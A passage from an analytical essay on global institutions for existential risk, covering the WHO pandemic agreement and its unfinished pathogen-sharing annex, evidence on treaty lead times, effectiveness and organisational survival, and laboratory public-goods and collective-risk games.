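The gap in supply explains only part of the gap in deaths averted. Rich countries have older populations, who were more likely to die of Covid-19, so the average dose saved more lives there. But the average doesn't show who received the last doses. A dose for a healthy young adult in Europe probably did less good than one for an unvaccinated nurse or elderly person in a poor country.

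Watson and colleagues estimate that meeting COVAX's target would have raised the number of lives saved in low-income countries by 45 per cent, which on their figures is about 80,000 people. Meeting WHO's target would have raised it by 111 per cent, or about 200,000. Both numbers are small beside 19.8 million, but they may be too low, because the calculation assumes that each country gave more doses on the same schedule, and in many poor countries most doses came late in the year.

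Governments had prepared for this problem, but for a different virus. In 2011 they adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which vaccine makers sign contracts promising WHO a share of their production in a flu pandemic. Nothing similar covered coronaviruses. This supports Gardiner's doubt, against Karnein, that anyone can list the worst dangers in advance. Experts had identified the right general danger and knew that coronaviruses could be deadly, yet the arrangement covered only the type of pandemic they most expected. However, a specialised body with a slightly wider mandate would have been enough.

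Other preparations failed as well. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but many governments did little for weeks afterwards. The 2019 Global Health Security Index had ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries, yet both suffered badly. Plans and agencies were evidently not enough when leaders were slow to use them. Tedros had said in 2017 that the world was not ready for a pandemic, but WHO had no power to make its members act.

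### What the pandemic agreement requires

Governments set up a negotiating body in December 2021, and it finished its text on 16 April 2025 after 13 formal rounds, according to IISD's *WHO member states adopt pandemic agreement* (2025). The last obstacle was technology transfer, the sharing of the knowledge needed to make drugs and vaccines. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025) describes a final session of more than 24 hours in which some countries wanted sharing to be strictly voluntary and others wanted stronger duties to share. Under the final text, states promote transfers "as mutually agreed", which leaves the decision largely with the companies that hold the knowledge.

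Countries approved the Pandemic Agreement in committee by 124 votes to none, according to Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Assembly adopts the Pandemic Agreement* (2025). Eleven abstained, including Russia, Iran, Italy and Poland. The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted the agreement the next day, 20 May 2025. It is only the second agreement of its type in WHO's history, after a 2003 convention on tobacco.

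Under the text in "The World and Japan" Database (2025), states must draw up plans to prevent and detect outbreaks, including those that spread from animals to people or escape from laboratories. They must strengthen their health systems and drug regulators, attach fair-access conditions to the research they fund, and report on what they have done. Phrases such as "as appropriate" and "subject to the availability of resources" qualify most of these duties. A committee will eventually review states' compliance, but it may not punish anyone, and its recommendations will not be binding. The agreement also denies WHO any authority to order lockdowns, vaccine mandates or travel bans.

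The most specific promise is that in a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it makes them. The manufacturer would donate at least half of that amount, and WHO could buy the rest at affordable prices. WHO would then distribute the products according to risk and need.

Watson and colleagues' figures imply that the countries they studied gave about 5.5 billion first and second doses in the first year. A fifth of that is 1.1 billion, only slightly more than COVAX had delivered by January 2022. The main advantage would be timing, because WHO would receive its share from the first batches on, when each dose can go to someone at high risk. WHO would also have contracts in place before the emergency and would not need to compete with richer buyers during it.

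However, the promise binds only manufacturers that sign contracts, and it could fail in the same way COVAX did if governments stop exports. Under the agreement, states merely recognise that emergency trade restrictions should be targeted, proportionate and temporary, and that they should avoid stockpiling much more than they need. A government could therefore hold back vaccines in a future pandemic and argue that it was keeping to the rules.

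For existential risk, prevention matters more than the fair distribution of vaccines, because an engineered pathogen might spread too fast for a vaccine to arrive in time, or kill too many people before it did. The treaty's duties on prevention are also light. Third World Network, a group that campaigns for developing countries' interests, reports that richer countries wanted an annex of duties on prevention and surveillance. Most developing countries opposed it, and the compromise was non-binding guidance with no assurance of extra money. Their reluctance is understandable, since they would have had to pay for surveillance that protects everyone.

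### The annex that governments left for later

Negotiators reached agreement in 2025 partly by postponing the hardest subject, the terms of a system called Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS). Under this system, which includes the production promise, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and in return get a fair share of the products that companies develop from them. The agreement establishes the system in principle but leaves the terms to an annex. No country can sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement enters into force only thirty days after the sixtieth ratification.

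This resembles a framework convention but lacks one of its advantages. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer could become law while governments argued about CFCs, but the dispute over the pandemic agreement's annex holds up everything else, including duties that nobody disputes any longer. Developing countries had a reason to want this, since they might otherwise have had to share pathogens under one part of the deal while waiting indefinitely for the benefits in another.

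Under the resolution adopting the agreement (WHO, 2025), the annex was to be finished by May 2026. In March 2026 Tedros warned against the temptation to take more time. He thought the political climate was getting worse and feared an agreement that "exists only on paper", according to CNA's *WHO chief urges countries to complete pandemic agreement* (2026). The negotiators missed the deadline, and it was moved to May 2027. After the ninth round ended on 13 November 2026, they reported significant progress and planned three more rounds for January, February and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026).

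The central dispute is about who may see a pathogen's genetic sequence and on what terms. Developing countries want users to sign enforceable contracts with WHO, while developed countries favour anonymous access, as Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports. Developing countries have good reason to want contracts, because a company that downloads a sequence anonymously can make a vaccine from it and owe nothing to the country that shared it. But companies were able to design vaccines within days in January 2020 because the genome was published openly. A system meant to make the response fairer could slow it down if registration and contracts delayed access by even a few weeks. Negotiators could reduce this danger by having companies sign before a pandemic begins, as flu vaccine makers do.

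Member states also have to decide which pathogens the PABS system covers. In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, Ramakrishnan (2026) describes a draft with a broad definition that includes any pathogen that could spread steadily among people and cause a pandemic emergency. Whether to add a list of examples and whether to leave out influenza remained open. Ramakrishnan also reports that some delegations saw "no reason for Parties to rush", given what was at stake. Tedros, however, says that the next pandemic will not wait. The choice is between setting up an institution early and taking longer to design it well. After five years of talks, though, it is not obvious that another year will improve the design much.

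Even if the Assembly adopts the annex in May 2027, governments must still ratify the agreement. WHO's tobacco convention took 21 months from adoption to entry into force, and it needed only forty ratifications. If the pandemic agreement took as long after the annex was adopted, it would enter into force in early 2029, a little over seven years after governments decided to negotiate it. Its members would hold their first conference within a year of that, and would set up the committee that reviews compliance only at their second.

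The agreement could still be useful despite the seven-year wait. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a pandemic as bad as Covid-19 is 2 per cent a year. The chance of one during those seven years would be about 13 per cent, so the agreement would probably be in force before the next such pandemic. The critics' complaint about the delay is therefore less damaging than doubts about whether the agreement will do much once in force.

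As a stopgap, the resolution also urges states to follow the relevant provisions voluntarily if a pandemic emergency begins before the agreement is in force. That would at least give them a common text to work from. But COVAX also relied on rich countries being willing to leave doses for others, and in 2021 they no longer were when supplies were short.

### The American withdrawal

The United States took no part in the final talks because President Trump had announced that it would leave WHO, according to BBC's *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty*. The American government says the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, according to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an account hostile to the agreement. The arrangement therefore lacks a country that paid for much of the vaccine effort in 2020 and is home to several of the most important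 manufacturers. American companies might still sign contracts with WHO, but their government would have no duty to encourage them or to let the doses leave the country.

Precious Matsoso, who co-chaired the negotiations, called the agreement a "future-proof system that will stand the test of time", Taipei Times (2025) reported. Robert F. Kennedy Jr, the US Health Secretary, claimed that it would "lock in all of the dysfunction of the WHO pandemic response", according to UN Geneva's *Nations adopt historic pledge guard against future pandemics* (2025). The agreement's terms don't really support their shared assumption that it would be hard to undo. A state may leave on a year's notice once it has been a member for two years, and members must review how the agreement works every five years. They can amend it by a three-quarters vote if consensus fails, though an amendment binds only the states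 that accept it. Lock-in is therefore a small danger, and a greater one is that members will leave when the agreement becomes inconvenient, as the United States left WHO.

The agreement is also evidence against Piper's view that a devastating catastrophe would create support for a body with real authority. Covid-19 reached nearly every country and killed millions of people, and governments responded with a text that expressly denies WHO any power over them. Piper could answer that only a worse catastrophe would create that support. But the pandemic also made many people hostile to lockdowns and to WHO itself, so a worse one might increase both the demand for a global authority and the resistance to it.

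### Amending rules that already existed

While one group of diplomats negotiated the agreement, another amended the International Health Regulations, which governments had adopted in their present form in 2005. The regulations require states to report dangerous outbreaks and allow WHO's director-general to declare an international emergency. Formal work on the amendments began in May 2022. The Assembly adopted them in June 2024, and they entered into force in September 2025, three years and four months after the work began.

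The legal procedure explains much of the difference in speed. Amendments to the regulations bind every member that does not reject them by a deadline, whereas the new agreement binds only states that ratify it. A government that does nothing is therefore bound by the amendments but not by the agreement. Members of the Montreal Protocol tighten limits on chemicals in a similar way, except that they cannot opt out individually.

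The amendments created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", along with a committee to help states carry out the regulations and a mechanism to coordinate funding. The agreement takes its definition of a pandemic emergency from the regulations and uses the same funding mechanism. The regulations themselves were slow to develop. WHO's members asked for a revision in 1995 and adopted it ten years later, with SARS fresh in their minds, and it entered into force in 2007. The recent amendments were fast because earlier officials had already done the slow work, as the IAEA's staff had before Chernobyl.

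WHO has also created several smaller bodies without a treaty. Tedros lists ten initiatives that WHO began during or after the pandemic, including a fund for poorer countries' preparedness run with the World Bank, a centre in Berlin that analyses signs of new outbreaks, and a laboratory in Switzerland where countries can deposit pathogens for others to study. These are neither stopgaps in the strict sense nor the kind of institution Ord describes. They can start within a year or two because participation is voluntary, but that also leaves governments free to stop funding them.

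The quicker routes left out the hardest promises. Neither the amended regulations nor the voluntary bodies give poor countries a claim on a fixed share of vaccines, which the annex is meant to secure. The faster procedure also depended on countries' agreement, and the United States rejected the amendments within the time allowed, so they do not bind it either.

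## What the record of treaties and international organisations shows in numbers

The pandemic agreement will probably have a lead time of a little over seven years. Whether that is slow for a treaty depends on what is normal, which has to be judged from a larger sample than a few famous agreements. Such samples also offer some evidence on whether treaties achieve their aims and whether international organisations keep working.

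### How long treaties take

Most statistics count time from the date governments adopt a treaty's text. *Environmental ratification moves* (Mazzega, 2024) covers 51 treaties on the environment and the sea adopted between 1958 and 2018, and gives the time until entry into force for 49 of them. *Number of Countries to Enter into Force*, a list from the non-profit Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), covers 29 treaties on intellectual property and 21 on other subjects.

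| Sample | Treaties | Median wait | Mean wait | Median number of countries required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment and sea (Mazzega) | 49 | 4.4 years | 4.7 years | Not given |
| Intellectual property (KEI) | 29 | 3.6 years | 4.1 years | 5 |
| Other subjects (KEI) | 21 | 1.9 years | 3.4 years | 20 |

The means exceed the medians because a few treaties take much longer than the rest to enter into force. The slowest in Mazzega's sample, a 1997 UN convention on shared rivers, took more than seventeen years.

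In KEI's figures, the typical agreement on other subjects needed four times as many ratifications as the typical intellectual property treaty, yet it took about half as long. This gives little support to the idea that requiring fewer ratifications speeds up a treaty. Because the subjects differ, the comparison doesn't prove that the number is irrelevant, but how much governments want the treaty probably matters more.

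How quickly countries ratify a treaty depends partly on what they have to give up. Half of the countries that ratified the Paris Agreement did so within 328 days of its adoption. For the rivers convention, it took 4,812 days, or about thirteen years, for half to ratify. Under the Paris Agreement each country sets its own emissions target, while the rivers convention limits what a country may do with water that its neighbours downstream also need. Among the nuclear agreements, too, those with the lightest duties came first. Mazzega reports that over the past fifteen years governments have moved towards regional and bilateral agreements with flexible aims.

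Some reasons for ratifying have little to do with a treaty's subject. Russia reportedly ratified the Kyoto Protocol to gain admission to the World Trade Organization, and other governments have obtained money or concessions in return for joining treaties. At home, lobbies and legislatures can delay ratification. *Delayed ratification* (Haftel and Thompson, 2013) looked for domestic causes of delay in investment treaties between pairs of countries. A 2011 draft of the study argues that ratification makes a promise more credible because it embeds the promise in a country's own institutions and strengthens the groups that support it. Some of the robustness that Ord wants may therefore develop during the delay that his critics complain about.

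The medians still make treaties look quicker than they are, because they leave out treaties that never take effect. According to the Union of International Associations (UIA), the UN Secretary-General held 179 multilateral treaties by June 1968, and only 138 had entered into force. Some of the other 41 were probably recent, but even a treaty that almost every diplomat needs can take a long time to enter into force. According to a note to the UN Watercourses Convention's *Article 36*, governments adopted the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the rules for treaties, in May 1969, and it entered into force in January 1980.

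The medians also leave out negotiation time, which varies too much for a simple correction. Negotiation took nearly all of the test ban's eight and a half years, about half of the lead time of the ozone layer's framework convention, and just over a third of the Montreal Protocol's. If talks last as long as the wait that follows them, the median environmental treaty needs about nine years. That is far less than the thirty years in the worked example of a late institution, but the result may be only a framework. WHO's members adopted their tobacco convention in 2003 and a protocol on the illicit tobacco trade in 2012. According to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, the protocol entered into force in 2018, fifteen years after the convention was adopted.

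### Whether treaties achieve their aims

A treaty can enter into force without changing anything. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) pooled studies of treaties' effects to try to establish how often treaties work. Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that the team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records over ten years and found 224 such studies. His co-author Mathieu Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?* that only about 82 of them gave enough detail to combine, and that the team ended up analysing 53 treaties. Those 53 are a small fraction of the more than 250,000 treaties that exist.

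The studies measured different outcomes, from child labour to migration. To compare them, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. Chance is unlikely to explain a Z-statistic far from zero. But Z-statistics also grow with the number of observations, so a small effect can produce a large one if it is measured precisely. They are therefore more useful for judging whether a treaty had any effect than for judging how much good it did.

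Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that only treaties on trade and finance showed measurable progress towards their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security showed none. Even among studies of social outcomes, two of the largest intended effects came from a trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, whose members had less child labour and easier migration. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst record, with studies linking it to more child labour, worse human rights practices and no improvement in health. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that they will face little punishment for breaking them.

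Outside trade and finance, the only design feature with a promising association was enforcement through penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. The team's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had listed policy area and enforcement among the comparisons to make, so the researchers did not pick out these patterns after seeing the results. If they are right, the pandemic agreement will probably struggle, because its compliance committee will oversee states but have no power to punish them.

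Large negotiating forums also seemed to produce weaker results. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that governments water down a text as they try to satisfy more countries, which is what Cihon and colleagues would expect. Treaties from economic bodies such as the World Trade Organization had measurable effects, whereas those from UN agencies did not. This is discouraging for anyone who wants nearly two hundred countries to found an institution through the UN. But economic bodies mostly produce economic treaties, so the difference may be due to the subject rather than the forum.

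Failing to detect an effect doesn't show that there was none, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties may look ineffective because nobody has studied them rigorously enough. Governments also choose which treaties to join. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, a 2019 study of child deaths and vaccination, points out that some governments ratify with no intention of keeping their promises, perhaps to gain entry to an organisation or to escape criticism. If abuses were already getting worse in those countries, comparing them with other countries could wrongly suggest that the treaty was the cause. The evidence on this convention is also more mixed than the pooled result implies, since an earlier analysis by the political scientist Beth Simmons had linked ratification to somewhat higher measles vaccination.

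Self-selection can also make a treaty look more effective than it is, if the governments that join would have behaved well anyway. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins reply in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can attract willing governments and still constrain them after they join. That is surely right in principle, but researchers have to estimate the size of each effect from data, and the two sides of the dispute interpret the data differently.

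Treaties also differ in the difficulty of their subjects. Researchers cited in *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* call a problem benign when countries want the same thing and malign when their interests conflict, as when a country upstream pollutes a river and those downstream suffer. Trade is a fairly benign subject, because each government wants access to the others' markets and can close its own in retaliation. Trade treaties might therefore do well regardless of their design. Penalties might not explain compliance either, because governments may accept them mainly where they already intend to comply. In that case, adding penalties to a treaty on a malign problem might only drive countries away. The ozone treaties were an environmental success and had trade restrictions behind them, but they could have succeeded because of those restrictions or because governments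 already intended to comply.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a treaty, and this matters most when the treaty is meant to stop something from starting. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no nuclear weapons before they joined and have none now. A study that compared them before and after joining would find no change, even if the treaty had kept several of them from building a bomb. Statistical studies may also miss other kinds of effects. For example, the tobacco convention proved very important when Uruguay had to defend its tobacco rules before a legal tribunal.

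For these reasons, the results do not establish that most treaties fail. But defenders of new institutions still have little statistical support for believing that treaties outside trade and finance usually succeed, so they have to argue for each design on its merits.

Studies that measured treaties' effects from the date of signature found the largest effects. Those that measured from ratification found much smaller ones, and those that measured from entry into force found none. Poirier and Hoffman think that negotiating and signing may change governments' behaviour through social pressure, before any legal duty exists. If so, the years until entry into force matter less than critics suppose, and even a treaty that never enters into force may do some good. But governments may instead sign after they have already decided to change course, in which case the treaty did not cause the change.

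### Whether organisations last

Ord wants an institution that works for centuries. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them, or 39 per cent, had ceased to exist. These 218 lasted 23 years on average, and about half of them ended within two decades.

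The 23-year average leaves out all organisations still running, so it is not the life expectancy of a new one. Of the 24 organisations founded before 1900, 11 still operated in 2015. If the 24 were founded on average about 140 years before 2015, and losses continued at the same rate, a little under one in five would last 300 years. This rough calculation from a tiny sample suggests that an institution lasting three centuries would be uncommon but not absurd.

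Cooperation can continue after an organisation ends. In 101 of the 218 cases, a successor took over or the organisation merged with another. Dijkstra et al. (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, looked at 26 major organisations that governments had closed and found that legal arrangements or assets carried over in 21 of them. The League of Nations, for example, handed several of its functions to the United Nations, but only in 1946, after the war it had been founded to prevent. A successor to an institution for existential risk would likewise be of little help if the catastrophe came first.

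War is also when organisations most often end. In the 1940s, 29 per cent of existing organisations closed, compared with 5 per cent in the 1980s. A later study by Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, *What Kills International Organizations?*, again finds that outside shocks are a leading cause of closure. Seventeen of the 19 technical organisations, including those for post and telegraphs, survived the First World War, while both security organisations closed. An institution with power over weapons would resemble the security organisations more than the technical ones, and it would have to keep working through the wars and other shocks that have ended many organisations.

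Researchers disagree about which designs last longest. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data, organisations tended to last longer if they had many members, a global reach, or a broad or technical remit. She suggests that a diverse organisation can shift to other work when its work in one region or subject runs into trouble. This gives some support to the wide remit that Ord and Gardiner favour. However, successful organisations also attract members, so a large membership may be partly a result of survival.

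Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, studied 150 organisations and found, more narrowly, that only the size of the secretariat significantly predicted whether an organisation ended. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni did not measure staff or budgets, so the large memberships in her data might partly stand in for large secretariats. A body with many officials can find new tasks and allies when governments lose interest. On this evidence, founders of an institution for existential risk should worry at least as much about staffing as about how many countries join.

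Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, found that 10 per cent of major organisations had ended, against 33 per cent of minor ones. In their explanation, governments keep a poor organisation because replacing it would be expensive and uncertain, or they give it a new purpose, as they did with NATO after the Cold War. Officials also defend their own jobs. An organisation can therefore survive without doing its original work well, which could lead to the danger Cihon and colleagues warn of, an inadequate body that nobody can replace.

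*Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) classifies international economic organisations from 1950 onwards. About 52 per cent were functioning, 10 per cent were essentially dead, and nearly 38 per cent were "zombies", which continue to operate but make no progress towards their aims. Organisations were more likely to be functioning if their secretariats could attract talented staff and set policy with some independence.

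The 52 per cent rate is for economic bodies, so it is only a starting point for a body concerned with existential risk. Suppose the institution in the worked example had the same chance of functioning, and governments were certain to found it. It would then be about as good as the stopgap, instead of clearly better, under the distribution of risk drawn from Ord's estimates.

In a later policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray distinguishes life, stagnation, change, and decline or death in international organisations, and proposes tracking an organisation's meetings and activities against its past record. This could warn governments early that a safety body was declining, but it would not measure whether an active one was making people safer.

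Recent withdrawals and budget cuts are a severe test of this record. *The Survival of International Organizations* (Dijkstra, von Allwörden and colleagues, 2025) describes a decade in which populism, the Trump presidency and emerging powers have challenged many organisations. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* (Borzyskowski and Vabulas) concludes that some kinds of withdrawal hasten an organisation's end, but that the departure of a dominant regional power can prompt reform or the return of countries that had left.

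Budget cuts may be more dangerous than departures. If Debre and Dijkstra are right that secretariats protect organisations, the UN's current cuts and WHO's loss of American money remove some of that protection. It will take years to see which bodies recover, because an inactive organisation is usually counted as dead only after ten years.

### Why averages over ordinary treaties may mislead

Critics of slow institutions can cite these figures, but some of the figures are also evidence against quick agreements. A treaty that governments conclude within a year or two usually imposes light duties and no penalties, and Hoffman and colleagues found little sign that such treaties work. This objection does not apply to stopgaps that one government can carry out alone. The difficulty for defenders of institutions is that the features that would make an institution worth waiting for would probably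 lengthen the wait. Penalties seem to offer the best chance of making it effective, and a large secretariat the best chance of making it last. Yet the Soviet Union rejected Baruch's inspections and punishments, and UN members would not pay for a single envoy.

How far these findings apply to existential risk is uncertain. Ord acknowledges in his essay that nations share an interest in avoiding catastrophe but will disagree about the burdens. The problem is therefore benign in one respect and malign in the other. Nobody knows which matters more, and nobody can find out from a sample made up largely of treaties on wildlife, copyright and tariffs.

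Success would also be very hard to detect in the data. Suppose the yearly chance of a nuclear war is 1 per cent and a treaty halves it. The chance of fifty years without a nuclear war rises from about 61 to 78 per cent. This is a great benefit, but fifty such years would be only about 1.3 times as likely with the treaty as without it, so they would be weak evidence that the treaty had worked. A method that relies on measurable progress would probably miss a treaty worth more than all the others in the sample.

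That is a reason to distrust low estimates of what an institution could do. High estimates are also suspect, because ordinary organisations often get another chance. The Arab Maghreb Union, which links countries in North Africa, stopped holding meetings in 1994 and resumed in 2012. Trade in the region could recover from eighteen idle years, but humanity might not survive a similar lapse in a body meant to prevent extinction.

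## Laboratory games on building institutions and avoiding a shared loss

Laboratory experiments avoid one weakness of treaty statistics, because researchers can run the same game with and without a rule. People play for real money, and a selfish choice costs the group more than the player gains. The results give some idea of whether people act in time to prevent a shared loss and how long an institution takes to repay its cost.

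Most of the experiments are versions of the public goods game. *Honour, Shame and Climate Change* (Hauert, 2015) describes a version in which four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter doubles the pool and divides it equally among all four. If everyone gives everything, the pool grows from 80 tokens to 160 and each player ends with 40. If one player gives nothing while the others give everything, each player receives 30 from the pool, so the free rider ends with 50 and the others with 30. If nobody gives anything, everyone keeps 20.

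More generally, a player who starts with w and gives g earns

w − g + a·G,

where G is everything the group gives and a is the amount each player gets back per token in the pool. With n players there is a dilemma whenever a is less than 1 but n·a is more than 1. In Hauert's example a is 0.5 and n·a is 2, so each token given costs the giver half a token but makes the group one token richer. Players usually start by giving a lot, then give less and less as the rounds go by.

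### Reaching a target to avoid a loss

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, used a game to study how groups try to prevent a disaster. Groups of six played ten rounds. Each player started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 per round towards protecting the climate. If the group paid at least €120 in total, the players kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing it, depending on the version of the game.

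A player who paid the fair share of €20 was left with €20 for certain. In a group that paid nothing, a player would keep an average of €4 when the risk was 90 per cent, €20 when it was 50 per cent and €36 when it was 10 per cent. So paying was clearly worthwhile only at the highest risk. Even then, only about half of the groups reached the target, because each player hoped to pay less than the others.

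Precautions are often less expensive than they were in this game. Players had to give up half of their money, which was worthwhile only if the risk exceeded 50 per cent. The measures that Shulman and Thornley recommend would cost well under 1 per cent of American output, so a far smaller risk could justify them. The failures at 90 per cent risk are more worrying, because those groups failed even though acting was clearly in their interest.

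Later researchers varied the game. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* compared the 90 per cent version, as a baseline, with groups whose members started with between €20 and €60. The players did not share the effort fairly. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* likewise reports that poorer players contributed disproportionately. The dispute Ord expects between nations over sharing burdens thus appears even in groups of six.

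Players in Milinski's game knew exactly how much their group had to contribute to avoid the loss. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't know this. At the University of Magdeburg, 400 students played in groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to every member of the group, but if the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

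When players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. For ten of those 20 groups, the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, but this did not worsen their results. In each of the two groups that failed, a single player had given far less than promised. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, groups pledged more than 150 chips on average but bought fewer than 80. Sixteen of 20 groups bought too few to have any chance of avoiding the loss. The other four had at most a one in five chance, and all four failed.

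The reason is that uncertainty about the threshold lowers what a player gains by buying one more chip. With a known threshold of 150, a player who holds back when everyone else buys 15 chips saves at most €6 but triggers a €15 loss. With an uncertain threshold, each chip beyond the hundredth reduces the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. The ordinary €0.05 return brings the buyer's gain to €0.20, but the chip costs €1 because the group has already used up its cheap chips. The group as a whole gains €2 from it. This makes the problem an ordinary public goods game again, and players behave accordingly.

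Existential risk is much more like the uncertain version of the game. Nobody knows how many warheads civilisation could survive, or how much caution would make a new technology safe. Ord wants his institution to improve forecasting, which could narrow the range, but Barrett and Dannenberg think most of the uncertainty about climate thresholds can't be reduced. They recommend treaties that give countries other reasons to join, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol.

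*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a 2025 study, reports that other experiments have confirmed that cooperation collapses when the threshold is uncertain, but that players still contribute more than they do with no threshold. So a vague warning of disaster probably helps, though often not enough. Theorists have also modelled when players should contribute, and *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* states one model's conclusion in its title. The experiments suggest that many players won't follow this advice.

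### When the benefits go to later people

In the games described so far, the players who paid were also the ones who stood to lose. *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game* (Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues, 2013) changed who received the benefit and when. Players could immediately keep any money they held back, but the reward for reaching the target came the next day, after seven weeks, or after several decades, depending on the version. In the version lasting decades, the experimenters would put the reward into planting trees, and the benefit would be spread over many more people.

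The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* reports that seven of ten groups reached the target when the reward came the next day, paying €108 on average. When the reward came seven weeks later, four of ten groups reached it, and the average payment was €83. When the reward went to later generations, groups paid less than half the target amount, and Time reported that none of the 11 groups succeeded.

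The difference between seven groups and four could easily be chance, so the experiment does not show that a delay of a few weeks matters. The difference between seven of ten groups and none of 11 is very unlikely to be chance. But in the last version the benefit both arrived later and went to other people, so it is unclear whether the players were impatient, cared less about strangers, or doubted that planting trees would help anyone much. Any of these would lead to the behaviour Gardiner describes, in which generations pass on burdens.

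Hauser, Rand and colleagues, in *Cooperating with the future* (2014), found more concern for later people, but this concern was not enough without a rule. In their game, a "generation" was five players who shared a pool of 100 units, from which each could take up to 20. If they took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next generation. If they took more, every later generation got nothing. After each generation there was an 80 per cent chance of another. According to Evonomics, the players were workers hired through the website Amazon Mechanical Turk.

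When everyone chose freely, 68 per cent of players took no more than their fair share of ten units. Yet of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation, only four were still full. Two were full in the third generation and none in the fourth. A few greedy players caused most of the depletion, because one person who takes 20 units can empty the pool even if the other four take ten each.

The experimenters then let each generation vote on how much everyone should take, and applied the median vote to all five players. All 20 pools survived to the end of the game. The rule is so powerful because three restrained players out of five are enough to win the vote. If 68 per cent of people show restraint, a random group of five will include at least three restrained players about 81 per cent of the time, but all five will show restraint only about 15 per cent of the time. The rule also reassured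 players that others would not take advantage of them, and the share who showed restraint rose to 88 per cent. At that rate, restrained players have a majority in almost 99 per cent of groups.

Voting worked less well when players had to hold back more. Each ten-unit cut in the safe total made a pool about 15 percentage points less likely to survive. Voting also failed in the long run when it did not bind everyone. In another version of the game, three of the five players were bound by a vote among themselves, while the other two took what they liked. This rule saved roughly three pools in four in any one generation, so it would seem to be working to the people living under it. But Hauser and colleagues resampled the players' decisions and estimated that only 1.5 per cent of pools would survive 15 generations under this rule, compared with 84 per cent when the vote bound everyone.

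This is good evidence that a binding rule can protect later people even when a minority does not care about them. It also gives reason to expect trouble from an institution that leaves out one or two major powers. Hauser and colleagues cite the Kyoto Protocol as an example of a partly binding rule. The closest real counterpart to their successful rule is majority voting under the Montreal Protocol, though countries had to agree to that procedure first.

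A working paper by Bayle and colleagues (2026) supports the view that short-sightedness is not the main obstacle. In a similar game, they compared generations of one person with generations of three people who decided at the same time. They conclude that a generation can ruin the resource by failing to coordinate, even when its members care about the future. That fits Gardiner's belief that people care about their successors but existing institutions fail to use that concern. It also means that better coordination among people alive today, which some stopgaps provide, may achieve part of what he expects from institutions for the future.

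### How long punishment takes to pay

Many proposed institutions would punish rule-breakers. In laboratory games, players can often pay to reduce one another's earnings. This makes free riding less attractive, but it costs both the punisher and the punished money. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2015) notes that groups that can punish often earn less overall than groups that cannot, though the gap tends to narrow as a game goes on.

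Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton suspected that earlier games had been too short, according to *The benefits of punishment* (2008), a news report on their experiment. They had fixed groups play for either 10 or 50 rounds, with or without punishment. Over 10 rounds, punishment brought little or no gain. Bryner reports in *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests* that over 50 rounds, players who could punish earned much more. Gächter told her that once free riders knew there were punishers in the group, the threat was usually enough, so players rarely had to carry it out.

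Earnings fell sharply in the fiftieth and final round. National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* explains that players then either took a risk or punished others, since nothing they did could have consequences later. A sunset clause in a treaty might have a similar effect if members expect the treaty to lapse.

Engelmann and Nikiforakis object that the experiment restricted how players could punish one another. The restriction matters for international institutions because a powerful state can retaliate when penalized. If each penalty provokes another, the losses from punishment may not shrink over time as they did in the laboratory.

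Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach asked whether people would choose such a system. In their 2006 experiment, 84 people played 30 rounds in seven groups of 12. At the start of every round, each player chose either a community without sanctions or one where members could reward and punish one another. Each community then played its own public goods game. A punisher gave up one token to take three from another member.

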